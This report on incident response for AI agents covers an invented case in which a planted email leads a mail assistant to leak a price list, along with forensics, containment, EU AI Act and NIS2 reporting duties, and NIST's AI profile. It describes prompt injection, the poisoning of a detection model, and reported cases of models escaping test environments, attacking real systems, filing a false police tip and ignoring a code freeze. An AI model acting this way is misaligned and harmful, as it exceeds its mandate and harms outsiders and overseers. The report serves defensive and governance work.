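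Even after Priya's call, the log may mislead the team. If the assistant acts through her account, the log shows that Priya sent a confidential file to a stranger. An analyst would reasonably suspect a stolen password or a dishonest employee, and the company's list of incident types may have no better match. The log should record that the assistant acted, on whose behalf, and in response to which request. The company has to set this up in advance because nobody can add the information on Friday.

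With that record, ordinary code can compare the action with the task. Priya asked for replies to routine mail and didn't mention a file. A rule could hold a message for review if the assistant attached a shared file that the user didn't name and the recipient first contacted the company within the past month. Suppose the assistants send 500 attachments a week to outside addresses and the rule holds 40. Checking those at two minutes each would take 80 minutes a week. The rule would miss a leak to an established supplier whose mailbox an attacker had taken over.

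Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster version of this kind of monitoring in the company's own tests. A classifier checks for attempts to aggressively probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action is better than only sending an alert, because a sent email can't be recalled reliably. But a similar block on a mail assistant would produce more false alarms, because sending attachments to outsiders is part of its job, while the behaviour Anthropic's classifier targets is rarely legitimate in a test.

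The agencies' fourth practice, on validating and securing monitors, matters especially when the monitor is another LLM, because the planted message may influence it too if it reads the message. A monitor that receives only the action, the recipient and the user's request is less exposed. The SOC can test its alarm by having a test account's assistant attempt a forbidden but harmless action, such as sending a dummy file to an outside address that the SOC controls.

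### Analysis: which evidence to keep

In an ordinary investigation, the team copies the affected disks, collects logs and preserves their integrity. A copy of Priya's laptop would reveal little here, because the assistant runs on the provider's servers. Its behaviour depended on material that existed together only for a few seconds:

| Evidence | Why the investigator needs it | Who usually has it |
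|---|---|---|
| Priya's request and the messages the assistant read | Shows what task it had and what may have influenced it | The company, if it logged them |
| The assistant's instructions, including any the provider added | Shows which limits it had | Partly the company, partly the provider |
| Each tool call, with its result | Shows which file it opened and where it sent it | The company, the provider or both |
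| The assistant's memory before and after the session | Shows what may affect later sessions | Often only the provider |
| The exact model version and settings | Allows a meaningful replay | The provider |

The team should export the assistant's memory and the session before it shuts anything down, because the memory may change whenever someone uses the assistant and the provider may delete session records after a fixed period. The team can collect the mail server's logs later, since they will still be there in a few days. It should also ask the provider to preserve its records, which goes faster if the contract already specifies who must answer such a request and how soon.

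Keeping the full record of a mail assistant's work creates a second copy of the employees' mail, which is attractive to the next attacker. One compromise is to keep complete records for a few weeks under strict access controls, with a way to stop deletion once an incident begins. Three weeks would have been plenty in this case, but not for the false police tip, which went unnoticed for ten weeks.

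The investigator will want to replay the session to see whether the planted message caused the leak. Model output varies between runs, so the assistant may not send the file the next time. Suppose it would do so in 6 percent of replays. The probability that ten replays show nothing is

$$0.94^{10} \approx 0.54$$

After ten harmless replays, the investigator still can't rule out the message as the cause of the leak. The team needs 49 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing the leak at least once. It has to run them in a copy of the system where the email tool records emails without sending them, or a replay may leak the file again.

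Comparing replays with and without the message gives better evidence of the cause. If the assistant sends the file in 6 of 100 runs with the message and in none of 100 without it, the message is very likely responsible. If the message made no difference, all six leaks would occur in the same set of runs only about 3 percent of the time. If the assistant leaked equally often without the message, the investigator would check whether it overreaches on its own, and the event might be a control incident after all.

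Anthropic used a related method on one of its more serious incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The model may have attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated. In September, Anthropic reported that it had edited a transcript to make clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This result weakens that explanation, though it comes from modified versions of a recorded session. The company published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

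Few customers could do the same. They may have lost part of the original input, or the provider may have since replaced the model. A replay on a newer version tests whether that version would leak the file, which is useful but doesn't explain what happened on Tuesday.

### What only the provider can see

After finding the message, the SOC searches for other mailboxes it may have affected. A phishing investigation would begin with everyone who received it. Suppose nine employees did, but the assistant read it in only four of their mailboxes. In one of those four, the assistant also saved the note about future price lists but had no reason to send anything yet. A search limited to leaked files would miss that mailbox, and the assistant might send the next price list from there.

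The company can search only its own records. If the provider's other customers received the same message, the provider may be the only one able to connect the cases. It may also be the only one that knows whether it had changed the assistant's hidden instructions that week, whether its safety filter examined the message, and whether data left directly from its servers.

The scale of Anthropic's search shows how unequal the two positions are. The Next Web reports that the company scanned 481 million transcripts, found the models that had reached the open internet, and notified all the affected parties. It also reports that all the incidents occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner. Only someone with records from many tests could notice that pattern. For the mail assistant, the equivalent would be the provider searching all its customers' sessions for one planted message. Customers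 may not want to give it that access to their mail, but they could agree to a narrow automated search for the message, with the results going only to the customer concerned.

### Containment: what to switch off

The usual first moves do little here.

| Action | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Reset Priya's password | Anyone using the old password | The assistant, if it has its own access token |
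| Isolate her laptop | Programs on the laptop | The assistant on the provider's servers |
| Block the stranger's address | Mail to that address | Leaks to any other address |
| Remove the assistant's permission to send | All leaks by email | Reading, searching and saving notes |
| Revoke all of the assistant's access | Everything it does in the company's systems | Nothing there, but the planted text stays in its memory |

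Removing the assistant's permission to send is a sensible first step. It takes effect for all 600 employees and loses no evidence. Employees can still use the assistant to read and summarise, but they write their own replies until the SOC knows more. If the assistant can also share files by link or create calendar invitations for outsiders, the SOC has to block those routes too. A complete shutdown is safer if nobody is sure which tools the assistant has.

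Either step requires preparation. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend building ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and they link this to RS.MI-01, the CSF outcome on containing incidents. They also recommend a policy that sets the response to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces it automatically. For the mail assistant, the policy could require that its permission to send be removed within five minutes of a confirmed leak, and specify who on duty may restore it. Without such a policy, an analyst has to decide alone whether to take a popular tool away from the whole company.

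Telling the assistant to stop sending files would not contain the incident, as Replit's users learned from the code freeze. The SOC has to block them through the mail system or the access token. It should also check for scheduled tasks and other agents the assistant has given work to, since these may continue after the original session ends. Analysts should discuss the incident somewhere the assistant can't read, because ordinary emails about the planted instruction may end up in its input.

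### Eradication without a patch

With malware, eradication means removing the program, fixing the flaw that let it in and changing any stolen passwords. The mail assistant needs the same clean-up, but the planted text may have spread in forms that look like normal work. The original message is in nine mailboxes, and the assistant has notes in two memories. The assistant may also have put part of the message into a summary that Priya forwarded to a colleague, and the search index for company mail contains another copy.

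Searching for the exact words finds the message and the index entry, but probably not a note in which the assistant paraphrased the instruction. The SOC can find those notes if each one records which session created it and which documents the assistant had read by then. It can then delete everything the four affected sessions produced, including some harmless notes. Without those records, the only reliable option is to clear everything the assistant has stored in memory for the affected users.

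The weakness remains, because even retraining by the provider wouldn't guarantee that the next malicious message fails. The SOC can instead block the route the attack used, for example by requiring a person's approval before any shared file leaves the company, or by keeping messages from unknown senders out of sessions that have access to confidential folders. In the incident file, the team should record the weakness as reduced and name the control that now limits it, because marking it "fixed" would mislead whoever handles the next case.

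### Recovery: a clean assistant can leak again

An organisation verifies the integrity of its backups before using them (RC.RP-03) and verifies the restored systems (RC.RP-05). For a server, this often means comparing its files with a trusted copy. If they match and the vulnerability is fixed, the server can return to service.

The team has to check a mail assistant's model version, instructions, permissions, memory and the documents it can search. The company can compare most of these with a saved configuration. Memory is harder to check because it changes every day and no approved copy exists. In this case, the team knows the message arrived on Tuesday morning, so it can restore Monday's memory. In a slower attack, it might not know how far back to go.

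But Monday's assistant was also the one that leaked the file. Its memory held no planted text and its settings were unaltered, yet it would be just as likely to act on the same message again. Restoring a clean state is enough after a disk failure, but not here. The title of the agencies' seventh practice reflects this by calling on organisations to verify and "strengthen" containment before agents resume their work.

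Testing only the model would give limited assurance, because an assistant that reliably ignores this message may still follow a differently worded one. The new control is easier to test. The SOC tries to send a shared file from the assistant's account without approval, and the mail system should block it every time, whatever text led to the attempt. The company can then return the permission to a small group first and watch the held messages for a week.

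A drill would show in advance how well all this works. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills and simulations for control incidents, covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. For the mail assistant, a team could place a harmless marked file in a shared folder, have a test session send it out, and measure how long it takes to notice, remove the permission to send, and produce the full record of the session. The time needed to produce the record is likely to be the most revealing, because that step requires an answer from the provider.

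### What the agencies add, and for whom

The agencies acknowledge that much of their advice is existing security practice applied to agents, and they cite the CSF and the guidance by Nelson and colleagues throughout. Eight of the ten recommendations under the first key practice refer to specific CSF outcomes. For example, limiting an agent's access falls under PR.AA-05 (access permissions), and restricting its network connections falls under PR.IR-01 (protecting networks from unauthorised access). A SOC that already follows the CSF closely can fit most of this work into its existing plans.

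The two remaining recommendations show more clearly what the framework lacks. For one, the policy for automated responses, the agencies cite the guidance by Nelson and colleagues. They cite nothing for the other, which is to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits. Ordinary software doesn't need such instructions, because its code determines what it does. The instructions behind the false police tip didn't set clear limits, since they banned destructive submissions without mentioning forms. Clearer instructions would have helped, but a model can ignore them, so Anthropic's decision to cut off live web access is the stronger measure.

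Some of the other recommendations also go beyond a SOC's normal work. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams usually expect this of attackers, not of a program their own company installed. Anthropic's review of its recent tests supports the advice. The review found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own test environment to reach external resources it shouldn't have, but it did find configuration errors that models had used. None led to a compromise outside the environment, so some may fit the agencies' definition of a near-miss, which a SOC would not log if it recorded only completed incidents.

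The practices are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the practices emphasise models not yet released and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but some recommendations suit an AI laboratory better than a company with a mail assistant. For instance, a customer of a hosted service has no model weights to protect from copying, and a strict list of permitted network addresses would prevent the assistant from answering new suppliers.

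The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards organisation OASIS Open, published its AI Incident Response Framework in 2025 for defenders whose AI systems come under attack. The framework adapts the familiar response stages to threats such as prompt injection, and covers forensic investigation and the complications that agents introduce. It therefore applies to the leaked price list, which the agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out. The false police tip fits the agencies' definition but falls outside the coalition's framework, because no one attacked the model.

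A company with agents needs both. It could base its technical procedure on the coalition's framework, because the evidence and the containment steps are much the same whether or not there was an attacker. It could take from the agencies the definition of a control incident, the practice of recording near-misses, and the duty to tell people outside the company. That duty is easy to neglect when the agent has harmed someone else and the company's own systems are fine.

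NIST intends to bring more of this into its general guidance. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises the findings of the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The key areas it lists for future work include evidence collection, clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users, and an update of the incident response guidelines, including the publication by Nelson and colleagues. Responsibility is the main unsettled point in the mail-assistant case, where the provider has much of the evidence, the company chose the permissions, and Priya made the request.

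### The people on the receiving end

Incidents that agents cause often affect outsiders who have no contract with the operator and may not know an agent was involved. In the invented case, these include customers whose negotiated prices were in the file. The company should tell these customers what leaked, and tell the provider about the message so it can warn others. Legal deadlines may apply, but a customer in the middle of a negotiation needs to know sooner than most deadlines require.

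In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026) argues that official guidance neglects victims of rogue AI agents and leaves them dangerously exposed. Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response and threat detection, so he has a commercial interest in persuading potential victims that they need more help.

The agencies' eighth practice is to coordinate with third parties, and they also recommend that operators create a channel through which outsiders can report control incidents. But these measures depend on the operator, or on a victim who already knows whose agent is responsible. The Philadelphia police had no reason to contact Anthropic, because the tip looked like a message from a member of the public. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to a model, and the police had to wait until the company found it.

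Parnes's criticism therefore fairly describes whom the document serves, though it understates the value of the parts on notification. An organisation that receives tips, orders or complaints through a public form would need different advice, such as how long to keep technical details of each submission and which developers to ask when a submission looks machine-written. The organisation could also require confirmation by phone before acting on a serious claim, which would also protect against false tips from people.

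## What does the law require that the frameworks leave out?

McIntosh and colleagues judged the frameworks partly on their readiness for the EU AI Act, but they worked from a draft and condensed its articles into phrases such as "AI-driven incident recognition". Most of the relevant duties in the final text, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), apply to high-risk systems, a limited class defined by intended use. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer fall on the deployer, which uses it.

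### From the draft articles to the final ones

The five core requirements kept the numbers they had in the Commission's 2021 proposal, while the two articles on what happens after release moved.

| Subject | Draft | Final | Main duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | 9 | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life; test it |
| Data and bias | 10 | 10 | Check data for harmful or discriminatory bias and correct it |
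| Logging | 12 | 12 | Record events automatically |
| Human oversight | 14 | 14 | Let people understand, override and stop the system |
| Accuracy and cybersecurity | 15 | 15 | Reach an appropriate level of both and declare the accuracy |
| Monitoring after release | 61 | 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance |
| Serious incidents | 62 | 73 | Report them to the authorities |

The biggest addition to the general frameworks is Article 9's requirement that providers test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Unlike a company that follows the CSF, the vendor of a high-risk triage tool would have to choose an acceptable error rate, such as missing at most 2 percent of attacks, and state the tool's accuracy in its instructions. But the Act doesn't say what that rate should be, so a vendor could try to justify 20 percent. Technical standards are supposed to supply the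 detail, and the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because those standards were late.

Article 10 is narrower than the rubric's requirement for "unbiased responses" because it covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A triage model that flags employees with foreign surnames more often could fall under Article 10. A model that classifies a domain name as safe because it contains "not-phishing" does not discriminate against anyone, so that weakness falls under Article 15. None of the seven articles sets a time limit for a model's answers, so the rubric's requirement for "timely" responses has no clear basis in them.

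Unlike the CSF, COBIT and ISO 27001, Article 14 names automation bias and requires that a system's design help its overseers stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved some unsafe requests even with the best approval screen.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which would have covered the 72 days before Anthropic discovered the false police tip. But the Act doesn't require a log to contain everything the model read, so a compliant log might not allow a replay.

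None of the seven articles requires "AI-driven incident recognition". Article 73 (reproduced in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*) requires providers to report serious incidents that their systems cause. People can find those incidents by reading logs or answering a customer's complaint. The rubric seems to treat this duty to report incidents caused by AI as a duty to use AI to detect incidents. The CSF, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 therefore failed this question partly because of a duty that doesn't exist.

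### Is a SOC's LLM a high-risk system?

A language model used for security monitoring usually isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III has an exhaustive list of high-risk uses, and security monitoring isn't on it. The closest entry, point 2, covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

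The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this exclusion to ordinary SOC work. Their examples include honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) and tools that help detect unauthorised access, suspicious email addresses or stolen data. Even a tool with a safety function falls under point 2 only if a member state has formally identified its operator as a critical entity.

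The word "solely" matters for agents with several jobs. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that watches an electricity grid's networks for intruders and alerts staff is not high-risk, but one that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions on shutdowns is. An attack could show up in both the networks and the operating data, so a utility might reasonably give both jobs to one agent, which would then no longer be solely a security tool. Splitting the work between linked agents wouldn't necessarily help, because the draft guidelines treat agents with a joint high-risk purpose as one system. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't be enough to avoid the high-risk class either.

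The July 2026 amendments make the exclusion less certain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds Article 6(1b), under which AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety count as safety components. An LLM that dismisses an attack on a waterworks could endanger health, and a recital can't override an article. However, the model's mistake does harm only through an attacker, and the draft guidelines exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. The Commission published that draft seven weeks before the EU adopted the amendments, so the final version may have to address the new article.

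Security tools can also enter the high-risk class by other routes, since recital 55 concerns only critical infrastructure:

- Point 4 of Annex III covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A tool that scores employees on how likely they are to steal data could qualify, and this is also where a biased model could do the most harm to individuals.
- Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidance on products identifies cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope. An LLM that guards a connected infusion pump against intruders might qualify, because an intruder could change the dose.

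The product route to high-risk status now covers fewer wireless devices. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document that treated AI security components in such devices as high-risk. The amendments exclude products from this category if they need an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

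For most SOCs, the Act's detailed requirements are useful as good practice but don't legally apply to their own tools. They matter more for other systems in the same company. For example, a bank's credit-scoring model can be high-risk, and the bank's security team may have to help protect it and keep its logs.

### Dates and missing guidance

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements. Annex III systems had been due to comply from 2 August 2026.

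| Provisions | Apply from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4), for all AI systems | 2 February 2025 |
| Monitoring and incident reporting (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

The second row is odd because Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. On a strict reading, the duty to report has applied since August but won't cover any system until December 2027.

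The Act also exempts a type and model of system that a provider lawfully put on the market before the relevant date, until its design changes significantly. That test suits a machine better than a hosted LLM, whose provider may replace the model without telling customers. It is unclear whether a new model behind the same product would count as a significant change.

The European Commission's guidance on serious incidents is also unfinished. Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission invited comments on a draft until 7 November of that year, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue separate guidance on monitoring after release.

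Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* reports that the draft lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions. A wrong verdict on an alert could therefore start a chain that ends in a report, but only if the harm is bad enough. The Act's definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, requires one of four results:

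- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The system may cause the result directly or indirectly. If a model misses 50 attacks and other defences stop them all, there is no serious incident under this definition, although a SOC would want to know about the misses.

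### What starts the clock?

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, applies through national laws to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as health and energy. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. All three laws in the table are binding, unlike the advice from NIST, NSA and CISA on reporting control incidents to the government.

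| | AI Act, Article 73 | NIS2 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | The organisation that suffers the incident | Developer of the frontier model |
| What it reports | Serious harm that an AI system causes, directly or indirectly | An incident that severely disrupts services or causes considerable damage, or could | One of four kinds of critical safety incident |
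| Start of the clock | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | The organisation becomes aware of the incident | The developer discovers the incident |
| Time limit | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a notification; another month for the final report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

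The AI Act's reporting deadlines are maximums. A provider has to report immediately after establishing a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

NIS2 requires the quickest reporting of the three and is the only one that covers incidents that could cause severe disruption but haven't yet. It applies whether or not AI was involved. SB 53 covers four much narrower categories: injury or death from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes injury or death, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

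### A wrongly closed alert at a hospital

Suppose a large EU hospital buys an alert-triage tool from a security vendor that built it on another company's LLM. At 02:00 on Monday, the tool closes an alert about an intruder in an administrator's account. At 06:00 on Thursday, ransomware locks the patient records. The hospital turns ambulances away, and a patient dies after a longer journey. The following Tuesday, an analyst finds the closed alert.

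Even with every part of the AI Act in application, the duties would be uneven:

| | NIS2 | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Warning, notification and final report | Support for staff's AI literacy | None |
| Vendor of the tool | A report only if the incident significantly affects its own services and NIS2 covers it | Support for staff's AI literacy; no Article 73 report | None |
| Developer of the LLM | Probably none | Possibly a report, under separate rules for the most capable models | None |

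The hospital must send its NIS2 warning by 06:00 on Friday and its notification by 06:00 on Sunday, two days before anyone knows about the tool's mistake. The mistake belongs in the final report, which covers the likely root cause. If patient data leaked, data-protection law also requires a separate notification.

The wrong verdict also delayed the hospital's legal duties. If the tool had escalated the alert on Monday and an analyst had confirmed that the intruder could disrupt care, the 24-hour period could have started then. Instead, it started 76 hours after the tool closed the alert. Under all three laws, the time limit starts when somebody becomes aware of an incident or discovers it, so missing an attack delays the report as well as the response.

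The vendor has no Article 73 duty, even though its product contributed to a death, because its tool is solely for cybersecurity and hospitals aren't among the operators in point 2 of Annex III. If the tool were high-risk, the vendor would have at most 10 days to report the death. It would also have to tell the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that might affect later study of the cause. This rule would be useful for LLMs because replaying the incident requires the original model version. The hospital can get some of the same protection through a contract that requires the vendor to preserve the model version and report known errors.

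The LLM's developer could have a duty to report even though the tool isn't high-risk. The Act has separate incident rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives time limits of 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The word "indirectly" in the definition might cover the wrong verdict. But the developer would first have to learn of the verdict, and the Act doesn't clearly require the hospital or the vendor to tell the developer.

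The one well-known report under the Act came from OpenAI, which informed the EU's AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers that incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In those cases the developer was running the model itself and could see what it did, which the developer in the hospital case can't do.

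SB 53 doesn't apply to the developer here. Nobody stole or altered the model's weights, and the model didn't escape control or deceive its developer. Catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and it must come from certain kinds of conduct. These include a cyberattack by the model itself and help with weapons of mass destruction, but not overlooking someone else's attack.

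If the LLM had been part of an infusion pump, the AI Act's high-risk requirements might have applied, but Article 73 still wouldn't have required a report of the death. For medical devices, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and leaves deaths and injuries to the existing device reporting system.

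## Do the AI-specific profiles and standards close the gaps?

The AI Act leaves most SOC tools outside its detailed requirements, so a security team that wants guidance on its LLMs has to rely largely on voluntary documents. One of these is *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) at NIST and the non-profit research organisation MITRE. It goes through all 106 outcomes of CSF 2.0 and notes what AI changes about each.

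NIST published the profile on 16 December 2025 as a preliminary draft, the stage before the initial public draft, and took comments until 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, the agency has since renamed the profile and is still reviewing the comments.

### Secure, Defend and Thwart

The profile has three entries for each outcome. The "Secure" entry covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, such as the mail assistant that leaked a price list. "Defend" covers using AI for security work, such as triaging alerts, and "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails. A SOC with a triage model needs both "Secure" and "Defend", because it relies on the model and also has to protect it.

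Each entry has a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), followed by either AI-specific advice or the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which Megas and colleagues use where they found nothing unique to AI. Even important outcomes may need nothing new. For example, monitoring outside service providers (DE.CM-06) has high priority under Secure because many organisations rent their AI, but the monitoring methods stay the same.

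The profile covers AI broadly, from LLMs to search engines and expert systems. Advice that has to fit all of these is often vague about LLMs.

### How many outcomes need something new?

Detect, Respond and Recover contain 32 outcomes. This table counts the entries for which the draft recommends only standard practice, including DE.CM-06, where the wording differs but the meaning is the same.

| Function | Outcomes | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
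|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 11 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Respond | 13 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Recover | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 21 | 5 | 20 |

About two thirds of the outcomes need nothing AI-specific for protecting AI systems. This supports the argument for technology neutrality, since most of the CSF's guidance on detection, response and recovery seems to carry over. The other 11 outcomes include several that gave the SOC trouble with the mail assistant, such as distinguishing an agent's actions from an employee's, preserving the right evidence and finding the root cause.

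By contrast, standard practice is enough for only 5 of the 32 when AI is used in defence. McIntosh and colleagues were also mainly assessing the risks of using LLMs for security work, so the many fails they recorded fit this column better than the first. The CSF seems to need fewer additions for a company that protects an LLM than for one that relies on its output.

The count is only a rough measure of the gap. Megas and colleagues call their choice of priorities and considerations subjective, and some of the AI-specific entries add very little. For DE.AE-03, on correlating information, the only point in the Defend entry is that combining several logs helps AI detect anomalies, but it helps just as much without AI. One Thwart entry on recovery lists software patches, new passwords and updated firewalls. Counting 27 Defend entries with specific advice overstates how much of the work is new.

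The count can also understate the gap, because "standard practice" may mean the authors overlooked a problem. The outcome on declaring incidents is probably an example.

### Who declares the new kind of incident?

Megas and colleagues write that "new categorizations need to be created" for incidents involving AI (RS.MA-03), but they don't list any. They also recommend criteria for triaging and validating AI-related incidents (RS.MA-02). However, the Secure and Defend entries both recommend only standard practice for DE.AE-08, under which a SOC declares an incident when events meet its criteria.

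A new category for agent errors doesn't help if the company's incident criteria leave those errors out, because an event normally has to meet the criteria before anyone assigns it a category. For example, if an agent offers customers a discount that nobody approved, but the criteria mention only malware, stolen accounts and unauthorised access, no one declares an incident and the category stays empty.

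The Thwart entry for the same outcome does recommend adjusting the thresholds and keeping the criteria explainable, but only for attacks in which the adversary uses AI. A company that followed the draft literally would therefore not revise its criteria to account for its own AI.

Organisations write these criteria themselves, and revising them for a new kind of system is arguably standard practice. That only partly excuses the draft, because organisations also choose their own incident categories, and Megas and colleagues still thought those needed a specific reminder. A company can avoid the problem by writing a declaration criterion for every new category. For "agent exceeded its task", the criterion could be any action that affects an outsider and falls outside the user's request. The October 2026 definition of a control incident would be a good starting point.

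The advice on containment (RS.MI-01) has a similar inconsistency. The Secure entry says that incidents started by AI can move at "faster-than-human speeds" but that containment methods remain the same. The Defend entry adds an AI-specific step, rapidly disabling a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges. The mail assistant isn't a defensive tool, so a company that read only the Secure entry for containment would miss that step. It would find similar advice in the Secure entry for ID.IM-04, on response plans, which includes reducing the model's access and restoring a stable version.

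For RC.RP-05, which covers checking restored systems, only the Defend entry recommends testing whether the AI performs as expected. A company would do better to read both entries for every agent, whatever its job.

### Separating an agent's actions from an employee's

Under DE.CM-01, the profile calls for AI traffic to be "tracked, logged, and monitored separately from other network traffic", so that an investigator can tell whether a person or an AI started an event. Under ID.AM-03, Megas and colleagues suggest dividing traffic into four groups: internal human traffic, internal traffic from ordinary automated processes, internal AI traffic, and all external traffic.

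Separate logging would have helped little with the mail assistant, which ran on its provider's servers and sent much of its traffic outside the company's network. The advice under PR.AA-01 to give every AI system its own traceable identity and credentials is more useful here. The mail log would then have recorded the assistant, rather than Priya, as the sender of the price list. An auditor can test this fairly easily by listing the company's agents, checking that each has its own identity, and tracing a sample of actions back to the agent that took them.

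The Defend entry for monitoring running systems (DE.CM-09) gives examples of suspicious AI behaviour, including unexpected file writes and calls to other programs. Watching for these might reveal an agent that deletes a database, but probably not one that sends an ordinary email to the wrong person. For incidents the SOC does notice, RS.AN-07 includes preserving the AI's inputs, outputs and "decision chains". That would give investigators much of the record they need, although a model's written reasoning may leave out the real cause of its decision.

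The draft also partly addresses shadow AI, one of the gaps Salahuddin and colleagues found. Under DE.CM-03, organisations should monitor how staff use internal and external AI tools. Megas and colleagues acknowledge under ID.AM-02 that AI built into purchased products can be hard to identify, so an asset register may still be incomplete.

### Finding the alerts that an AI got wrong

The most direct advice on misclassification, under RS.MA-04, is that analysts should review the AI's classifications and, when one is wrong, "flag it early and escalate to human analysts". This only works if someone notices the mistake. Analysts discover a false alarm when they investigate it, but a missed attack is hidden among the closed alerts.

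The model described earlier received 10,000 alerts and closed 9,781 of them, including one real attack. If analysts recheck 500 of the closed alerts at random, they have about a 5 percent chance of finding that attack, and at 12 alerts an hour the review takes about 42 hours. Replaying known attacks is a more efficient way to measure how often the model misses attacks. If it misses 10 of 200 replayed attacks, its miss rate on that set is 5 percent, although it may do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

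Under GV.OV-03, the Defend entry recommends three measures that the CSF doesn't mention: precision, recall and the human override rate. Precision is the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the model flags. In the example, precision is about 9 percent and recall is 95 percent. The human override rate is how often people reverse the AI's verdict. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a low rate can mean either that the AI is accurate or that analysts defer to it.

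Megas and colleagues warn against relying on a single score (ID.IM-01). They note that accuracy often gives an incomplete picture, and that an F1 score can hide what matters. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model in the example has an F1 of about 0.16. Another model could flag only 106 alerts, catch 10 of the 20 attacks, and get the same score. It would give analysts half as much work but miss 10 attacks instead of 1.

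The draft gives the example of an organisation for which false positives matter much more than false negatives, and it lists reducing false positives as a sample goal under GV.RM-01. A SOC usually has the opposite priority, so a team that copied these examples could make its model close too many alerts. However, under GV.OV-01, Megas and colleagues recommend checking whether reducing false positives has led to missed attacks.

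They also describe how an attacker can train a detection model to miss an attack (GV.SC-01). If the model keeps learning from daily activity, the attacker can repeatedly set off its alarm while the network continues to work normally. Over time, the model may learn that this behaviour produces false alarms and stop reporting it, and the attacker can then use it in a real attack. They suggest turning off continuous learning or validating the data first. An LLM with fixed weights doesn't learn this way, but a similar attack might work if the SOC gives it past verdicts as examples.

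Another suggestion (GV.OC-05) is to set a confidence threshold below which nobody acts on an AI's output. The entry doesn't give a value or a way to test whether the stated confidence is reliable. A threshold would be useless for the small models in Canale's study, which stated the same confidence in every answer.

### Misleading content, bias and delay

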